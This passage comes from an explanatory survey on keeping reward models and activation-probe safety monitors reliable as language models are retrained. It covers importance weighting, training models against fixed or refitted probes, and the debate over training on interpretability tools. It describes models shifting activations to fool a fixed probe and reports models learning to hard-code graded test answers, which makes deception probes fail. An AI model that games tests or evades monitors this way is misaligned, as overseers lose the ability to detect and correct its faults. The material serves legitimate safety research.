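where *s* is the spread of true quality among responses, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise the limit, and doubling it means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. All the comparisons came from one fixed model. The result is a reason to spend new labels on the current policy's responses, although Aouad and colleagues didn't test that alternative.

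### Reweighting old preferences

Human comparisons are expensive, so several methods try to update the reward model without new ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use *importance weighting*, which gives more influence to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

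*w* = π(*y*_w | *x*) π(*y*_l | *x*) / (π₀(*y*_w | *x*) π₀(*y*_l | *x*))

People's preferences don't appear in the formula because people should judge the same pair the same way whichever model wrote it. This assumption makes the formula a correction for covariate shift.

Suppose the original model wrote long responses 10% of the time and the current policy writes them 60% of the time. The weights for 1,000 old pairs are as follows.

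| Pair | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long responses | 10 | 36 | 360 |
| One long, one short | 180 | 2.67 | 480 |
| Two short responses | 810 | 0.20 | 160 |

Taken together, the weighted pairs match those the current policy would produce, but ten pairs now account for over a third of the training signal, and the effective sample size is only 70.

The variance is far worse with real text, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. For a pair of 100-token responses, if the current policy is 5% more likely than the original to produce each token, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely, the weight is 0.000035. Even after a modest update, a few pairs would outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on the error that is proportional to the largest possible weight,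 so if that weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

They therefore raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns the two extreme weights into 1.01 and 0.99. This nearly eliminates the variance but also removes most of the correction. The policies still did considerably better than those trained with ordinary RLHF. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter reward model, again used in place of human judges, preferred the policies' responses to reference answers.

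| Policy and task | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. Much of the gain may not come from the weights, because the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. None of the comparisons included a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of weighting.

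The method adds little training time, about 19% in one experiment, but it can't make up for missing evidence. If no old response was longer than 150 words, the reward model can't learn from those responses that 400 words is too long, whatever the weights.

### Adapting with unlabelled responses

Another approach uses unlabelled responses from the current policy. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train the reward model to reduce both the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the old comparisons and the distance between two sets of its last-layer activations, one from old responses and one from new. A small extra network estimates that distance.

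Wu and Choudhury repeated this adaptation after every pass of policy training on XSTest, where the policy had to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones. In an experiment with three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out questions than with a fixed reward model. With only ten labelled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples, the method raised average accuracy from about 0.84 to 0.92.

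Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the method can match the wrong groups to each other. This error would be especially risky for a safety monitor after the base rate of harmful responses changes. Suppose 10% of the old responses are harmful and 60% of the new ones are. If the two sets look identical in the last layer, the monitor has to flag the same share of each. A monitor that was right about every old response would flag 10% of the new ones and miss at least five out of six harmful responses.

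In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues instead give the reward model the policy's activations as an extra input and update a small part of the reward model at every training step. They label the highest-scoring response to each prompt as better than the lowest-scoring one. On a fixed set of preferences, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a 3-billion-parameter policy and to 78.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The test didn't measure accuracy on the current policy's responses, where overoptimisation occurs. If the reward model consistently ranks a bad habit highest, these labels will reinforce the error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating both models together may only lead to reward hacking that is better hidden.

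### What applies to safety monitors

Most safety monitors are not used to train the model, so the collapse at 200 nats is weak evidence of how soon a frozen probe or text monitor will fail. The number of useful retraining rounds may also differ.

The advantage of pooling should carry over if recent cases make up a reasonable share of the data. Recent cases were a quarter of the data in Wolf and colleagues' fourth round. Pooling did worse in the card fraud experiments, where recent alerts were a tiny fraction of the data.

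Importance weighting could help with monitors that read responses. Each labelled example is then a single response, so its weight is π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*). A developer could also use these weights to estimate recall on the new model before anyone labels its responses:

estimated recall = total weight of the harmful responses flagged / total weight of all harmful responses

The developer should first calculate the effective sample size among the harmful responses and label new responses if it is too small. For a probe, the developer also has to run the old responses through the new model to get current activations. Weighting doesn't help a monitor that reads only users' prompts, because the model doesn't write them.

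Refitting a monitor can't undo what the model has already learned. If a developer used an outdated monitor to choose training data, it may be safer to retrain the model from an earlier checkpoint.

RLHF can make other monitors stale too. Baldo and colleagues found repeated patterns in their policies' written reasoning, although the reward model didn't score that reasoning. A developer should therefore revalidate a monitor that reads reasoning after such training, even if the training never used that monitor. The reward model is a poor monitor for the finished policy, because the policy's remaining faults are likely to be ones that earn high rewards.

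## Training a model against its own monitor

Developers build reward models to train against, but they normally use activation probes only for monitoring. If a developer adds a probe's score to the training loss, the model learns to lower that score, possibly without behaving better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 paper from a team at ETH Zurich and Tübingen, tests whether updating the probe during training prevents this.

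### Adding the probe's score to the loss

The probe gives each token of a response a score *z*, and a score above zero means harmful. At each training step, the model responds to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The loss is

loss = average of max(0, 1 + *z*) + β × KL

The first term is zero for any token that scores −1 or less, so it stops lowering a token's score once the score is well on the harmless side. The second is a KL divergence that penalises the model for changing its predictions on ordinary, harmless conversations. Gradients pass through the probe into a LoRA adapter, so training can directly change the activations in whatever way lowers the score.

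The ETH team compared three ways of handling the probe:

- *Fixed*: the probe keeps its original weights throughout.
- *Updated*: after each step, the probe trains further from its current weights.
- *From scratch*: after each step, a new probe replaces the old one.

The last two methods used new activations from the current model but the same labelled text every time, 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from BeaverTails. Some runs used one linear probe, and others used a set of 16 probes on non-linear features, where any one probe could flag a token.

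Both models in the harmfulness experiments initially complied with dangerous requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 had no safeguards against them, and the team had removed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals by editing out the activation directions that produced them. After up to 50 training steps, a separate language model scored the models' responses to 40 new harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (full and useful compliance).

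| Probe used in training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Fixed | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| From scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With a fixed probe, the first term of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying. Either kind of refitting made them far less harmful. The scores in the table are too noisy to show which kind is better. Elsewhere, the paper gives the Llama model trained with one updated probe a score of 0.35 on the same 40 requests, compared with 0.22 in this table.

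### Why updating the probe matters

Suppose that harmful text scores 2 and harmless text scores −2, and that training shifts every score down by 4.

| | Harmful text | Harmless text | Loss on harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| After the shift, fixed probe | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| After the shift, updated probe | 2 | −2 | 3 |

The shift removes the whole loss if the probe is fixed, but an updated probe also moves its boundary down by 4, so the shift doesn't reduce the loss. The real runs behaved very similarly. With a fixed probe, the activations of harmful and harmless responses moved together until the harmful ones lay on the safe side of the boundary. The updated probes turned by as much as 90° from their original direction as they followed the model.

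Once the probe follows such shifts, the model can lower the loss in two ways. It can write responses whose activations resemble those of harmless text, or it can represent harmful and harmless text so similarly that no linear probe can separate them. The second would make the probe useless as a monitor. To check for this, the ETH team trained new linear probes on the finished models and tested them on held-out labelled text. These probes separated harmful from harmless text almost as well as probes had before training, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.87 on Mistral (0.88 before) and 0.87 to 0.90 on Llama (0.89 before).

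The models' behaviour changed, but often not in ways a developer would want. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Others wrote code with the dangerous part missing. A large share of responses, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The loss penalises harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like.

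The improvement was also fragile. After further fine-tuning on 400 ordinary conversations, the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its refusals intact, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tunes a probe-trained model should retest its behaviour.

To improve honesty, the team trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B against updated probes, which had learned from responses labelled honest or dishonest. The MASK benchmark measured how often the model, under pressure, avoided contradicting what it said when asked plainly. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with several linear ones, and the responses stayed coherent. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team picked the most honest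 of up to 30 checkpoints using the same 100 prompts that produced the scores. The paper gives no honesty results for a fixed probe, so it doesn't show that updating was necessary for honesty.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same pattern for harmfulness with fixed, updated and reinitialised probes. Its set-up is so similar to the ETH team's that it adds little independent evidence. However, it reports that a new probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer, whereas the ETH team found that some later layers became harder to read when the probe started from scratch after each step.

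### Toxicity training with held-out probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) left some probes out of the model's training to test whether these would also become less accurate as the model changed. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, and asked it to respond to toxic online comments. They trained each probe on 500 of the model's responses, which a text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

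The model was trained in two ways. In the first, it wrote five responses to each prompt, and a probe was used to select the least and most toxic. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then made the least toxic response more likely and the most toxic less likely. The probe was used only to select training examples, so no gradient passed through it. In the second, the model learned to imitate toxic comments with a fixed probe's score added to the loss, so gradients did pass through the probe. Some runs used ten probes instead of one.

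The last three columns give AUROCs after training. "New" probes learned from the finished model's activations.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
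| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. DPO with probes clearly reduced toxicity, while adding a probe to imitation training prevented only about three toxic responses in 100. All the probes used in training still ranked responses well afterwards. Wehner and Fritz think that imitation training lowered the scores but mostly preserved their order, and that a lower threshold would therefore restore much of the accuracy. That would resemble the shift in the ETH experiments, but Wehner and Fritz didn't report error rates at the old threshold.

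They conclude that a developer who can retrain probes afterwards has little need for held-out ones or for ten at once. In the first row, however, the new probes did worse than the held-out ones. They also suggest that choosing examples with a probe, rather than with a text classifier, better preserves what the probe reads. Each row comes from a single run with noisy results, so this is only tentative evidence. The toxicity comparison is also biased towards the text classifier, because the same classifier measured the final toxicity rate.

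### Whether gradients pass through the probe

A fixed probe failed badly in the ETH experiments but kept most of its accuracy when it only chose examples for DPO. A likely reason is that when gradients pass through the probe, training can move a response's activations across the probe's decision boundary without changing the text.

Reinforcement learning normally doesn't directly train a model to produce the same text with different activations. When the probe's score is part of the reward, it only affects how much more or less likely each sampled response becomes. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, describes a proof of this by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues. The model can still learn to write text that the probe underrates, and its activations can drift as a side effect. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, refitting the probes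 during reinforcement learning made little difference to how honest the models became. That fits the explanation, because the models weren't being directly trained to move their activations across the probe's boundary, which is what refitting would counter.

The same review describes another safeguard, from the interpretability company Goodfire. A frozen copy of the original model reads each response, and the probe takes its activations from the copy, so changes in the trained model's activations can't affect the reward. Together with its probes, the resulting model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. The safeguard doesn't address responses whose wording misleads the probe.

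### Telling better behaviour from a moved representation

A lower probe score after training may mean that the model behaves better or only that its activations have moved. A test of behaviour that doesn't use the probe and the AUROC of a new probe on the current model help to distinguish these cases. The table assumes that the old probe's score has fallen.

| Behaviour test | New probe's AUROC | Likely explanation | What to do |
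|---|---|---|---|
| Better | High | The behaviour improved | Refit the monitor and reset its threshold |
| No better | High | The activations moved | Refit the monitor, and don't count the training as a success |
| No better | Low | A linear probe can no longer read the property | Use another kind of monitor |
| Better | Low | The behaviour improved, at least on the test | Don't rely on probes to confirm it |

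The ETH models trained with updated probes belong in the first row, and those trained with a fixed probe belong in the second. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change activations without training against the probe, so the results in the second row don't prove that the model learned to exploit the probe.

A held-out probe is only partly independent of the probe used in training. Wehner and Fritz found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between the weights of probes trained on different examples. If training shifts the activations along one probe's weight vector, the score of another probe whose weight vector has the same length will typically change by a quarter as much. The held-out probe's scores can therefore drift with the first probe's, and a developer who keeps the old threshold may mistake this drift for better behaviour.

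Developers have to keep the behaviour test out of training too. If they compare dozens of checkpoints on it and release the best, they are selecting for a good result on that test. The ETH team avoided this in the harmfulness experiments by choosing checkpoints with one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

### What old labelled text can miss

A new probe's labelled text limits what the probe can reveal. The ETH team trained its probes on the same BeaverTails responses before, during and after the models' training, and the trained models had written none of them. The probes' high AUROCs show that the models still represented old examples of harmful text differently from harmless ones. They are weaker evidence about any new kind of harmful response that a model might have learned to write.

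When the team ran a new probe on a harmless recipe written by the trained Llama model, the word "bomb" got the highest scores. The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the probe could equally be reacting to words common in harmful text, in which case it would miss harm described in unfamiliar words.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a clearer failure, which *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* also describes. They trained models on programming tasks where the model could see the test used to grade it. The models learned to hard-code the expected answer instead of solving the problem. General deception probes had separated such cheating from honest code with an AUROC of about 0.99, but their AUROC fell to between 0.38 and 0.66 after training. Refitted probes failed too, because their labelled examples still came from other kinds of deception.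 A new probe trained on examples of hard-coding reached 1.00.

The models had also become more likely to say that hard-coding was acceptable, which suggests that they no longer represented it as dishonest. All this happened even when no probe was used in training. To catch a new behaviour like this, developers have to sample the current model's responses, label them without using the probe, and add them to the probe's training and test data.

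### Whether monitors should enter training at all

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes the rule, which is that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the technique used to inspect that method. Training against the inspection technique would teach the model to defeat it, and developers would lose the ability to inspect the model where they most need it.

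The strongest argument for this rule is that it leaves developers something to check. If they train on behaviour, they can still inspect the written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning, they can still inspect the activations. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) points out that if developers train on activations and the bad signs disappear, they may only have produced activations that hide those signs. The commenter also expects companies to assume that a useful method is safe unless somebody proves otherwise.

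*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* quantifies part of the worry. It considers three possible outcomes of training: an aligned model (probability *A*), a misaligned model that the monitor detects (probability *W*), and a misaligned model that the monitor misses (probability *S*). Training against the monitor removes the misaligned models that it detects.

1. If it does nothing else, the other two become more likely in proportion, and the probability of an undetected misaligned model rises from *S* to *S*/(*A* + *S*).
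2. Training may also favour aligned models. Let *R* be the factor by which it raises the ratio of *A* to *S*. The new probability is then *S*/(*S* + *RA*).
3. This is no higher than *S* only if *R* ≥ 1 + *W*/*A*.

With *A* = 70%, *W* = 20% and *S* = 10%, step 1 raises the danger from 10% to 12.5%, and *R* must be at least 1.29 to prevent that. With *A* = 30%, *W* = 60% and *S* = 10%, the danger rises to 25%, and *R* must be at least 3. The more often a monitor finds misaligned models, the riskier it is to train against it. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows *R*. Estimating it would require training against some monitors and checking the result with unrelated ones, and a commenter on the post doubts that enough unrelated monitors exist.

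Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations. Some goals may be easier to specify with activations. For example, outputs alone may not show whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it was being observed. Nanda also questions how much protection a ban on training on activations provides, since lie detectors aren't yet reliable enough for a safety audit to depend on. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes or other tools may still work.

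The ETH results support part of this case. With 750 labelled responses of each kind, training against updated probes made Mistral less harmful than training with 750 pairs using DPO, which scored 0.15. DPO caught up only with about 5,000 pairs, when all methods used the same data. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the idea, argues more broadly for using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each training example.

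Nanda worried most that regularly refitting the probe would eventually teach a model to represent things in ways no probe can read. The ETH team found little sign of this except in the later layers mentioned above. But they trained for at most 50 steps, and they leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* defends some training on activations, but only if developers keep a separate measure that doesn't fail along with the one they train on. The two sides disagree mainly over whether such a measure exists and whether companies would preserve it. One exists for harmful or toxic text, because people can read and judge the responses. Hidden deception is harder to check. The ETH team's new honesty probes had an AUROC of 0.99 on text like their training data but only 0.73 on MASK, even before the model was trained against any probe. Training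 on activations is most promising for behaviour that outputs don't reveal, but developers are least able to check whether it worked in those cases. Until they have a better check, they should keep the probes they rely on to detect deception out of training.
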